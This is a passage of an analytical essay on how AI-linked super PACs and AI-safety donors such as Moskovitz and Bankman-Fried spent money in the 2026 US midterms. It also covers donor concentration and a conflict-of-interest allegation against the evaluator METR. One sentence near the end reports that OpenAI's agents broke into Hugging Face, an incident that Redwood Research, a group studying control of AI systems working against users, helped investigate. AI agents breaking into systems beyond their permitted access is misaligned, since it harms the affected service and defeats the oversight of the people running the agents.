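Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided at that point. In one, the Mississippi Senate race, it had backed the Republican incumbent, Cindy Hyde-Smith. She lost to Scott Colom, a Democratic prosecutor, after more than a week of counting, according to CBS News' *Democrat Scott Colom wins Mississippi 2026 Senate race, flipping seat in upset* (2026). A win in the other race could therefore bring the total to at most 42, or 88%.

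The spending figures are uncertain. Public First's total is its own count, and the two networks' totals add up to $117 million, while Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites an independent tracker's count of $79 million in AI super PAC spending across 68 House and Senate seats. Part of the difference is probably money spent outside those races. Leading the Future, for example, spent more than $2 million on the Florida governor's race, and a network also has staff and other costs besides advertisements.

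Claims about how much the networks raised need even more care. Leading the Future and its affiliates announced in April that they had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Yet the network finished the election with just over $20 million in the bank. That leaves more than $60 million unexplained after its reported spending, most likely because the announced total included promises. Super PACs have reason to count generously, since a large total is meant to frighten politicians before any money is spent.

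Anthropic has provided half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action, the network's non-profit, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). But Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the non-profit millions on condition that none of the money was spent on elections. Amodei's $1 million came with no such condition. The restriction on Anthropic's money may achieve less than it seems to, because the non-profit can use that money for lobbying and save other gifts for campaigns.

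### Reading the win rates

Leading the Future gave to many candidates who were going to win anyway, so these results don't show that it spent its money better. In Louisiana's Senate primary it backed Julia Letlow, whom Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* (2026) described as the front-runner for both the nomination and the general election in a solidly Republican state. In Oklahoma it backed another front-runner endorsed by Trump. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. A few days before the vote, Sledge calculated that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

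A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose that money has no effect at all, that a candidate in a safe seat wins 95% of the time, and that a candidate in a close race wins 40% of the time. If Leading the Future backed 40 safe candidates and 8 in close races, it should expect

(40 × 0.95) + (8 × 0.40) = 41.2 winners.

If Public First backed 6 safe candidates and 11 in close races, it should expect

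(6 × 0.95) + (11 × 0.40) = 10.1 winners.

These results almost exactly match the real ones, even though neither network's money had any effect in this example. The mix of seats is invented, so the match doesn't prove that the real money was useless, but it does mean we can't tell from the gap between 59% and 85% which network had more effect.

Nor would a useful effect be easy to see. If Public First's support raised each of those 11 candidates' chances from 40% to 50%, it would gain about one extra seat, and ordinary luck would often change the total by more than that. At $63 million for 1.1 extra seats, each would have cost about $57 million. (This counts no benefit from winning a grateful friend in a safe seat, which may be the main thing some donors want.)

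Other groups have claimed too much credit for results in the same election. Holzman reports in *Renewables Super PAC Takes a Victory Lap* that the Invest in Tomorrow Coalition, a super PAC for renewable energy, expected to win 12 or 13 of its 18 races and told reporters it had played a key role. But it had mostly spent against Republicans who voted to repeal clean energy subsidies, in a year when many Republicans lost.

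The effects of spending are more likely to show up in primaries, where few voters know the candidates and even a seat that is safe in November may be fiercely contested. Leading the Future spent $27.4 million on primaries because it thought money did more there to make candidates known and to shape their approach to AI, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. It put more than $1 million behind Melissa Bean, who beat several opponents to her left in a Democratic primary in Illinois, as Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* reports. That much money could matter in such a race, though her opponents might well have lost anyway.

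In North Carolina, one of Public First's super PACs spent more than $1.6 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly held off a progressive challenger, Nida Allam. The race was close enough that the money could easily have decided it. It is less clear that AI safety benefited. Foushee co-chairs the House Democrats' AI commission and promises to regulate chatbots, but Allam might have been at least as tough on the AI companies.

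### The Bores primary

The networks fought hardest over one House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, had co-written the RAISE Act, which imposes safety requirements on AI developers. In November 2025 Leading the Future made him its first target. According to Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, he was far behind the leaders in the Democratic field at the time, and the attention helped his campaign. He raised his profile further by presenting himself as the candidate the industry feared.

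By the June primary, Leading the Future had spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First had spent about $15 million for him. He finished second. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) wrote in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Big Tech's money had "buried" him, which leaves out that the AI network on his side spent considerably more.

The two networks' figures for the race add up to about $23 million, but Sledge found $21.3 million in federal campaign records. Reports largely agree on the $8 million spent against Bores, so the $1.8 million difference is probably in Public First's spending. Perhaps some of its $15 million went on costs that the records don't list as support for a candidate. Even on the lower figure, Public First spent about $13.2 million, or 1.6 times as much as its rival. The race accounted for more than 40% of what the two networks spent on all the primaries.

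The safety side outspent its opponents in Bores's race and lost. Its money may still have helped, since Bores started well behind and might have finished lower without it. The result also doesn't show that Leading the Future's advertisements worked. The winner, Micah Lasher, had campaigned on AI safety too, so he may vote on AI much as Bores would have.

Leading the Future may have cared more about the example it was setting. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the big technology companies, told WIRED that the network was trying to intimidate lawmakers into "not sticking their necks out on AI safety" (Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*). A state legislator considering a bill like the RAISE Act now knows that it could bring $8 million of attacks when she runs for Congress. She also knows that somebody might spend $15 million defending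 her, and donors such as Eliosoff want to provide that defense. If fear of the attacks stopped her from introducing the bill, nobody could count it among the effects of the spending.

Leading the Future lost support from two donors after the Bores race. Greg Brockman had planned to give it a second $25 million, about three times what the network had spent to beat Bores, but he backed out in September after strong opposition from OpenAI employees. The network's only named Democratic donor, the investor Ron Conway, distanced himself in October and said through a spokesperson that he wouldn't give again. The same month, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

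Brockman and his wife, Anna, remain very large donors. Miller and colleagues put the couple's giving for the election at $50 million, mainly to Republican campaigns. Since $25 million went to Leading the Future, about half must have gone elsewhere.

### Authors of AI laws in Congress

Public First's most useful victories may be those of Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law. Both will enter the House in January. Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener.

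The network's money can't have persuaded either man to worry about AI, because both had staked their careers on regulating it before the network existed. It could only affect whether they got to Washington. Backing them is a cheaper and more ordinary version of the plan to draft Moskovitz. In this version, donors look for someone who already agrees with them and has won elections before, and help him win a bigger one. A new House member has far less power than a president, but he can write a bill without waiting for an aide to make time for AI, and other members may ask his advice on the subject.

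It is unclear how much the donors affected the result. Rutinel made his record on AI central to his campaign, and he was a Democrat running in an excellent year for Democrats. A donor who supports a candidate like that gains a good ally if he wins, even if the donation made no difference, and it is easy to mistake gaining an ally for having changed the result.

### The Democratic wave

Democrats did so well that year that most other effects are hard to see. They won the House and flipped eight Senate seats, including those in Texas, Kansas and South Carolina. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters were also angry about the cost of living and a war with Iran.

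The AI industry's biggest bet on a competitive general election was in South Carolina. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham, a Republican whom Trump had picked for the race. Some sources give lower figures of $4.1 million or $2 million, but the latter covers only one of the two super PACs. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline," won the election.

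Mississippi offers a rough comparison with South Carolina. Trump carried Mississippi by nearly 23 points in 2024, according to The Korea Times' *Mississippi elects Democrat Scott Colom as state's first Black US senator* (2026), and Colom won narrowly, so the state moved about 23 points toward the Democrats. Trump carried South Carolina by 18, and Graham got 46.5% of the vote. If Andrews took nearly all the rest, she won by about 7, and the state moved about 25. Leading the Future supported the Republican in both states but concentrated its late money in South Carolina. If its advertisements there had persuaded many people, South Carolina should have moved less than Mississippi, but it seems to have moved slightly more. The comparison is weak evidence because it covers only two states with different candidates, and Hyde-Smith, the Republican in Mississippi, hurt herself by telling voters who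 complained about beef prices to eat something else.

Public First's losses support the same conclusion. Stan reports that in the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost, whether the network's donors wanted strict AI rules or loose ones. The candidates' party explains these losses much better than AI policy does.

Donors with far more money also failed. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the midterms, nearly four times as much as the two AI networks together. The Straits Times reports that $205 million of it went on a failed attempt to get Ken Paxton elected to the Senate from Texas. (Miller and colleagues put his Texas spending at $224 million, probably because they included other Republicans there.) The cryptocurrency industry spent heavily against Sherrod Brown in Ohio in 2024, when he lost his seat, and politicians in both parties concluded that the industry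 was dangerous to oppose. It spent $64 million against him in 2026, but he won. Brown was much the same candidate facing the same donors, so the national mood explains both results better than crypto money does.

Candidates still need money to introduce themselves to voters. The winning Democrats in Texas, Georgia and Michigan had raised and spent more than their Republican opponents, often with money from small donors. But another $10 million from a super PAC probably does much less in a Senate race where voters have already seen hundreds of advertisements than in a primary where they have seen none.

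Musk's money may still have helped him gain access to the president. Five weeks before the election, he sat next to Trump at the White House lunch. Donations weren't the only reason for that, but Trump had good reason to stay friendly with his party's largest donor and take his calls, whether or not Paxton won.

### Public hostility to AI

Voters disliked both AI and Republicans, and it is hard to tell how much each feeling contributed. In the NBC exit poll, two thirds said AI would do society more harm than good. In response to another exit poll question, 56% called AI and data centres "crucial" or a "major factor" in their decision. That figure is probably inflated. People tend to call an issue important when a pollster asks about it by name, and Shor's polling a few weeks earlier had put AI behind many other issues.

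Many winning Democrats campaigned against data centres or technology billionaires, but they also campaigned on prices and health care, and their opponents belonged to an unpopular president's party. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) judged that candidates weren't clearly winning or losing on AI alone. Public concern grew after that, but too many other factors affected the general election to isolate the effect of AI.

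Local ballot measures are clearer evidence because they have no candidates or party labels. Voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 such measures. In 2024, most people had no strong feelings about crypto and its donors could run advertisements about other things, whereas AI donors were spending on a subject voters had already made up their minds about. These votes offer safety advocates only limited comfort, because a resident who votes against a data centre over her electricity bill hasn't endorsed a licensing system for advanced models, let alone a treaty on superintelligence.

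The national swing toward Democrats can't explain the result of one contest, because both candidates were Democrats. Guardrails Alliance, a group critical of the AI industry, spent more than $1 million against Representative Jimmy Gomez of California and $300,000 in support of Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who beat him. But the party also swung toward younger and more populist candidates, according to The Nation's *8 Takeaways from Progressives’ Biggest Night in a Generation*, which is a strong alternative explanation for her win.

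### What the winners will do

Donors have had uneven success so far in using money to get the policies they want. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who then backed state AI rules that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its top beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails. Jimmy Panetta of California, who received nearly $600,000 from its Democratic arm, sounded more like his backers when he stressed American innovation and competitiveness, though he may already have held those views.

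Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective expects members of Congress to be much more afraid of voters than of the industry's super PACs. That is plausible for a public vote on a bill people have heard of. It is less plausible for a definition in a draft or a deadline that a committee extends by two years, where a donor's lobbyist may be the only outsider paying attention. The access that Kalla and Broockman measured would be most valuable in those cases, and exit polls would not detect its effect.

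Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed out after the election that regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats will have at least 55 seats, so they might need as many as five Republicans, as well as Trump's signature. But a law overriding state regulation would also need 60 votes. If Congress takes one up, researchers could compare the members Leading the Future supported with others from the same party who had similar records on technology. If those it supported voted for the override noticeably more often, the money it spent on safe seats would look much less wasteful than it does now.

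## What happens when a movement depends on a few donors

Public First spent about $15 million backing Alex Bores, who lost, and still had plenty left for the November elections. AI safety groups would find it much harder to recover from losing one of their main funders, because they have so few. In the past four years, one of the field's biggest donors has gone to prison. Another has faced accusations over shares in an AI company and has stopped funding work he no longer wanted to answer for.

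### Bankman-Fried's money in 2022

Sam Bankman-Fried ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and said he would give away most of his fortune on effective altruist principles. His main political cause was preventing pandemics. His brother Gabe ran a lobbying group, Guarding Against Pandemics, that asked Congress for billions of dollars to prevent them. In 2022 Bankman-Fried gave about $27 million to a super PAC, Protect Our Future, which supported Democratic primary candidates who took the subject seriously.

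Protect Our Future spent more than $10 million on Carrick Flynn, who was running for a new House seat in Oregon. Flynn had worked on AI policy at Oxford and Georgetown and had never held office. The super PAC allied with the House Democratic leadership, which usually stays out of contested primaries, then spent about $1 million on him too. Bankman-Fried gave that group $6 million at around the same time, and Flynn's rivals jointly condemned its intervention. Flynn said he had never met Bankman-Fried, but much of the coverage was about his support from a crypto billionaire. He came second with 18% of the vote, half the winner's share. Protect Our Future spent close to $800 for each of his roughly 13,000 votes.

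The money was more effective where a candidate already had local support. Protect Our Future spent around $1 million helping Valerie Foushee beat Nida Allam in North Carolina. The two faced each other again four years later, in a race that Public First spent money on.

FTX collapsed that November, after customers learned that it couldn't return their deposits. Prosecutors charged Bankman-Fried with eight crimes, including conspiracy to break campaign finance law. They dropped that charge because the Bahamas hadn't agreed to extradite him on it. At his trial they still argued that he had spent customers' money on politics, and their witness, an accounting professor, traced deposits to political donations. In 2023 the jury convicted him on all seven remaining counts, and the judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

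So no jury decided whether Bankman-Fried broke campaign finance law. But two of his executives, Nishad Singh and Ryan Salame, pleaded guilty to conspiring to make unlawful contributions. They had given millions of dollars of company money in their own names, Singh mostly to Democrats and Salame to Republicans, which hid its source. Prosecutors put the total political spending above $100 million, while Bankman-Fried had publicly given about $40 million. Prosecutors didn't accuse Flynn or the other candidates of knowing that the money belonged to FTX's customers.

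The groups Sam Bankman-Fried funded lost much more than the politicians did. The staff of his grant-making fund, the FTX Future Fund, resigned within days and warned that they probably couldn't pay many of the grants they had promised. The fund had committed about $160 million that year, some of it to AI safety. Groups that had already received their money could lose it too. A bankruptcy estate can often recover gifts that an insolvent company made in the previous two years, because the company got nothing of value in return. Effective Ventures, the charity behind several central EA organisations, agreed to repay nearly $27 million. The Alignment Research Center said it would return a grant of $1.25 million.

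FTX's new managers also asked politicians to return donations, but for most candidates this meant a few thousand dollars. Candidates couldn't return what Protect Our Future had spent on advertisements because they had never received that money. Foushee is still in Congress. Flynn lost six months before FTX collapsed, so news of the fraud couldn't have caused his defeat.

Dustin Moskovitz thinks the movement will probably miss the next scandal, as it missed FTX. In comments on an EA forum, he said the real problem had been the lack of "smoking guns", without which it is very hard to remove a powerful person. He thought the movement should press any new major donor with murkier finances than his own to accept an audit. That seems worth doing, but FTX had passed audits for 2021, and a small charity offered several years' budget is in a weak position to demand one.

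FTX had bought $500 million of shares in Anthropic, and its bankruptcy estate sold them in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, which benefited the exchange's creditors. Moskovitz had also bought Anthropic shares.

### What the Anthropic shares are worth

Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, when it was a few months old, and served as a board observer, which let him attend meetings but not vote. In early 2025 he and Cari Tuna moved their shares to a nonprofit so that they wouldn't personally profit from selling them, according to a New York Times article reposted by Jacobine (2026) as *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. Their spokesman, Mike Levine, declined to name the nonprofit.

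Outsiders have had to estimate the size of the gift. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* relays two figures from Forbes, which put the stake at $500 million in November 2025 and later said it was at most 0.8% of the company. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $965 billion in May 2026. It ended its first day on the stock market, 19 November 2026, at $1.75 trillion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*. The most the stake could have been worth on each date is therefore

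0.008 × $61.5 billion ≈ $0.5 billion,

0.008 × $965 billion ≈ $7.7 billion,

0.008 × $1.75 trillion = $14 billion.

The first result matches Forbes's $500 million, which suggests that the shares were worth this much when the couple gave them away and were already worth much more by that November. The last result is slightly too high because Anthropic issued new shares in the sale, which made each existing share a smaller part of the company.

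Moskovitz told the Times, "Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing." He called on Anthropic and every other leading developer to slow down.

Moskovitz's experience with Anthropic is some evidence that a worried investor can't easily steer an AI company. He invested at the start and sat in on the board, yet METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. He never had the votes to prevent this. Anthropic told investors it didn't want any one of them to have outsized control, and no venture capital firm owns more than 2%, according to Newcomer's *The Story of Anthropic's Cap Table*.

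Still, the share sale going ahead doesn't mean that Anthropic overruled Moskovitz, because his statement was about the pace of research and didn't ask the company to delay the sale. Dario Amodei had called for an industry-wide slowdown in September, and on the day of the sale he promised to take as long as safety required. Moskovitz may have encouraged him in private, but Jacob Coxon's resignation a few days before Amodei published his essay is a more likely cause of Amodei's position, and Coxon had no shares to vote either.

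Perhaps the investment mattered more for getting Anthropic started. Jaan Tallinn, who invested alongside Moskovitz, has argued that Anthropic would have raised the money anyway, because prominent AI founders have no trouble finding it. But according to Newcomer's history, venture firms passed on the company for years because they feared that its odd structure and fixation on safety made it a bad bet. Tallinn thinks the founders kept investors away because they didn't want the profit motive to shape their early strategy. Both could be true of different investors. If Tallinn is wrong, he and Moskovitz helped create one of the companies that Moskovitz now wants to slow down, and a seat without a vote was little to get in return.

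### The allegation about METR

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them with the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic announced an eight-week agreement of this kind with METR. Two days after Amodei's essay, the Substack writer Kevin Bass (2026) posted on X that METR couldn't be independent because it depended on money from a foundation whose wealth was mostly Anthropic shares. The post had nearly five million views when Protos reported on it, and it reminded several observers of Bankman-Fried.

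Bass called for a congressional investigation. His case joins several claims together, and they are far from equally well supported:

| Claim | What is known |
|---|---|
| Moskovitz put his Anthropic shares in a nonprofit | He and his spokesman confirm it |
| The nonprofit is Good Ventures, the couple's foundation | Moskovitz said the shares were in "our foundation"; its tax filing doesn't list Anthropic by name |
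| The shares are most of that foundation's wealth | Unproven |
| The foundation is a main funder of METR | METR names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving among its donors, though its list is incomplete |
| METR is on Anthropic's payroll | METR says it has never taken money from an AI company |
| The same money pays for alarming journalism | Coefficient Giving has given $3.7 million to the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism |

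Good Ventures' latest available filing allows a rough check of the claim about the foundation's wealth. It shows assets of $10.1 billion but puts private investments into unnamed groups. If those groups include the Anthropic shares at their early 2025 value of $0.5 billion, and the other $9.6 billion hasn't changed, the shares would have made up at most about 45% of the total at the May valuation ($7.7 billion of $17.3 billion). So they probably weren't a majority when Bass wrote, but at the closing price in November they could have been 59%.

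The whole accusation depends on its weakest part, the link from the foundation to METR. METR's listed donors include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, Britain's AI Security Institute and many others. It also takes money from pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's, which combine gifts from different people, so some of Moskovitz's money could have reached METR that way. Bass gave no figure for it in his post. Protos spread the story but said it hadn't checked whether it was true.

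The companies METR studies let it use their models extensively for free, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. But it could hardly test the models without access to them, and its published policy is to disclose in each assessment any conflict it can't remove.

If the money did reach METR, a harsh report that cut Anthropic's value by 5% would cost the foundation in the example about $385 million, or 2% of its assets. Even if the foundation then cut every grant by 2%, the effect on METR would be small. Annoying the donor himself would be a greater risk to METR, but this donor wants Anthropic to slow down.

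The theory is also hard to test, because almost anything METR published would fit it. Bass thinks a gentle report would protect the shares and an alarming one would feed the "doom" that brings in donations. For example, METR's finding that Anthropic was moving twice as fast as before worried safety advocates, but it might well have delighted an investor.

Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, replied that the Anthropic shares hadn't gone to his organisation. His reply is accurate but narrow, since most of the money Coefficient directs is still the couple's, whichever nonprofit holds it. He had already told Smith that Coefficient was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and had less of a personal stake than others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI.

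Some ties between METR and this circle were better documented. *Holden Karnofsky*, a 2024 profile on a METR website, disclosed that Karnofsky had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife, Anthropic's president. He was then directing AI strategy at Open Philanthropy and has since joined Anthropic. Ajeya Cotra, who used to oversee Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grants, now works at METR. Readers are entitled to know that the people checking Anthropic know the people running it, though none of this shows that METR has softened a finding.

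The charge about journalism is also partly right. Tarbell acknowledges that Coefficient supplied most of its funding as of 2025, and says it doesn't let donors control its reporting. But donors still have some influence through choosing whom to pay, as with the Horizon fellows.

### Work Moskovitz stopped paying for

In 2024 Good Ventures decided to stop funding several areas it had supported through Open Philanthropy. These included the welfare of insects and other invertebrates, research on whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally (usually called "digital minds"), and the rationalist community, a largely Bay Area movement for clearer thinking that overlaps heavily with AI safety.

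Moskovitz explained himself in a long series of forum comments. He said that controversial grants took energy and peace of mind as well as money, and that his energy and peace of mind were limited. He accepted the strain when he felt sure of the cause, as with his political giving, which made him anxious about retribution. But he had thought about insect welfare for a long time without being persuaded, and he would rather someone who felt strongly about it took over.

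Moskovitz said he cared about what he was responsible for, and objected to other people framing the decision as protecting his reputation. He didn't want to keep discovering that he had paid for a platform for someone he loathed. He blamed the rationalists' habit of judging an idea apart from its associations for letting such people in, and said he couldn't choose the community's norms, only whether to "fuel" them.

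He also worried about the wider movement's reputation. He thought research on digital minds encouraged people to imagine that AI safety was about machines waking up and turning on us, as in the *Terminator* films, when AI could cause a catastrophe in many other ways. An advocate trying to interest a senator in security testing might agree with him, but a researcher who thinks AI systems may one day suffer would say the question is too important to drop just because it sounds strange.

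Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong and a conference venue in Berkeley, was among the groups that lost support. It had also taken money from FTX, so it lost two of its main sources of funding in two years. Its head, Oliver Habryka, became one of the sharpest critics of the decision. Critics complained that the new limits applied to people and associations as well as projects, so a group linked to an unwelcome idea could lose funding for unrelated work. Moskovitz accepted that his decisions had had a chilling effect but said he hadn't intended it. Even researchers who never lose a grant may avoid subjects they think their field's main funder dislikes.

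Some of the withdrawals didn't last. Berger later announced that Good Ventures would again support digital minds research and would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work case by case. The second change matters politically because AI safety advocates need Republican allies to get a law through the Senate. For a time, their largest funder, one of the biggest Democratic donors in America, limited which right-of-centre work he would support. Other donors could have paid for the rest, but the field had few to ask.

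### Why a donor can't keep his distance

Moskovitz has suffered for his grantees' choices, just as FTX's grantees suffered for Bankman-Fried's. He says people in San Francisco still revile him for supporting Chesa Boudin, the district attorney voters recalled in 2022. He says he didn't vote for Boudin. In 2019, he and his wife made a grant for unrelated work to a group that later supported Boudin. They published a statement explaining this, which helped a little but didn't change the story people told.

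One donor once suggested endowing an independent grant-maker and letting it choose what to fund, so that critics would have to blame someone else for its decisions. His staff told him this was naive, and he came to agree. The public holds a donor responsible for whatever his money eventually pays for, no matter how many people decided how to spend it.

Drafting Moskovitz to run for president could therefore hurt the groups he funds. His opponents would go through the thousands of grants he has made, and a group studying shrimp or digital minds could end up in an attack ad because of a candidacy its staff had no say in. Moskovitz might also decide that it was safest to stop funding anything an opponent could mock, and those groups would then lose his money.

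### Would the field exist without them?

The best defence of these donors is that nobody else was paying for this work. Berger told Smith that today's safety infrastructure "clearly would not exist" without philanthropy. He meant groups like Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that might be working against their users. Coefficient helped Redwood get started and gave it $36 million in November 2025. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the following July, OpenAI brought in two outside groups, Redwood and METR, to work out what had happened. Governments now have their own safety institutes, but Berger says these have struggled to keep staff.

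Bass could have made more of the conflict of interest in Redwood's case. Redwood depends heavily on Coefficient's funding, and it was investigating the worst failure of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. If Moskovitz's Anthropic shares biased the people he funds, one would expect the bias to show there. But OpenAI chose Redwood knowing who funded it, and OpenAI had every reason to avoid an investigator it expected to favour Anthropic. This is modest evidence that people in the industry trust the work more than one would expect from the funding chart.

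Berger's claim is convincing about the past. In 2015 a group worried about AI escaping human control could have asked perhaps half a dozen people for large donations. The field may no longer need to rely on so few. METR announced $71 million in new commitments over six months in 2026, and the couple's foundation is not among the named donors. A safety group can now raise a lot of money elsewhere, at least if it is famous and its work is easy to explain, but a group working on digital minds would have a harder time.

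Moskovitz had watched the movement become "less and less appealing" to other funders as it spread into stranger fields, and he suspects that his being the only large donor also made it harder to find more. A wealthy newcomer may assume that Good Ventures has already funded everything good, or may not want to join what looks like someone else's project. When FTX arrived, Moskovitz felt that the field was finally getting a second major funder, and after its collapse he became fixated on the lack of one. If he is right, some of the money he gave replaced money that others would have given, though there is no good way to estimate how much.

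### More donors, and what they own

Nearly everyone in these disputes wants more funders, including Moskovitz, who said he would happily leave Open Philanthropy's board or see it expanded. More money seems to be coming. Smith cites Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimates that share sales by Anthropic and OpenAI will create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, though nothing compels them to.

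But this could give the field many more donors without making it much less dependent. Suppose a group replaces one $10 million donor with ten who give $1 million each, all of them Anthropic employees donating Anthropic shares. One donor's scandal or change of heart would now cost the group only a tenth of its income, but if the shares lost half their value, the group could still lose half its income at once. Critics could also tell a much simpler story than Bass did, because the money really would come from Anthropic.

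*ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* describes an earlier policy at METR, which Barnes founded, of accepting gifts from employees of AI companies as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its funding. METR now refuses gifts made by anyone employed at a frontier AI company or at such a person's direction. The stricter rule excludes some of the richest people who care about METR's work, but that is probably worth it for an organisation that judges those people's employers. A group that trains researchers or studies AI welfare has less reason to turn the money down.

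The opposite approach is for the AI company to pay its evaluator. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, and that it said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic is right about that, because an evaluator that a company can replace next year has a far more direct reason to be lenient than METR does. Companies also pay their own financial auditors, but those auditors work under accounting standards and a regulator that can punish a bad audit. AI evaluation has no agreed standards yet. Government funding would remove the evaluator's reason to be lenient but add another, because a president who wants no new rules could cut the budget of an institute whose findings supported them.

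Disclosure is easier, and some groups already do it well. Epoch AI's *Our funding*, a page by a research group that tracks AI progress, gives the date and amount of each donation of $70,000 or more. It shows at least $34.6 million from Coefficient Giving since March 2025, including $22.7 million in October 2026. MATS's *Financial Transparency* does the same for a programme that trains AI safety researchers. It reports more than $15 million from Coefficient in 2025, given through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Without the note "Coefficient Giving via", readers would see only the names of those two charities and would not know that the money came from Coefficient.

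METR names its donors but doesn't say on the same page how much each one gave. Publishing the amounts would have answered Bass better than any statement about independence. Moskovitz could also help by naming the nonprofit that holds his shares. He may have good reasons for keeping it private, but the secrecy makes a fairly generous act look like concealment.

Recusal works when one person has the conflict. A grant-maker married to an executive can leave the room when her company comes up, and METR can keep a former Anthropic employee off a review of Anthropic. It does little about a sole funder, since everyone who stays in the room still depends on him. (In government the law would be stricter, and would bar Moskovitz from most AI rules while he sat on the board of a foundation that held the shares.)

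Selling the shares would deal with the cause of the suspicion, and should become much easier now that Anthropic is a public company. If the nonprofit had sold everything in early 2025, it would have received about $0.5 billion for shares that may now be worth up to $14 billion, and the difference could pay for a great deal of malaria treatment or safety research. That is a serious argument for having waited, but it could also justify never selling. It is also odd for a foundation to have a financial interest in Anthropic growing as fast as possible when its founder thinks the company should slow down.

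Donors can also keep more distance from candidates. Flynn's campaign shows why that is sensible even when the spending is legal and nobody has done anything wrong. Voters heard about pandemics from a stranger backed by an unexplained $10 million, and many understandably asked about the money. A donor who wants politicians to take a subject seriously might do better to support people who already have a following, as Public First did with Scott Wiener, and to keep the research groups he funds well out of campaigns. Bankman-Fried funded the candidates, the lobbying group and the researchers at the same time, so after his downfall, people who had never worked on an election had to explain their connection to him.
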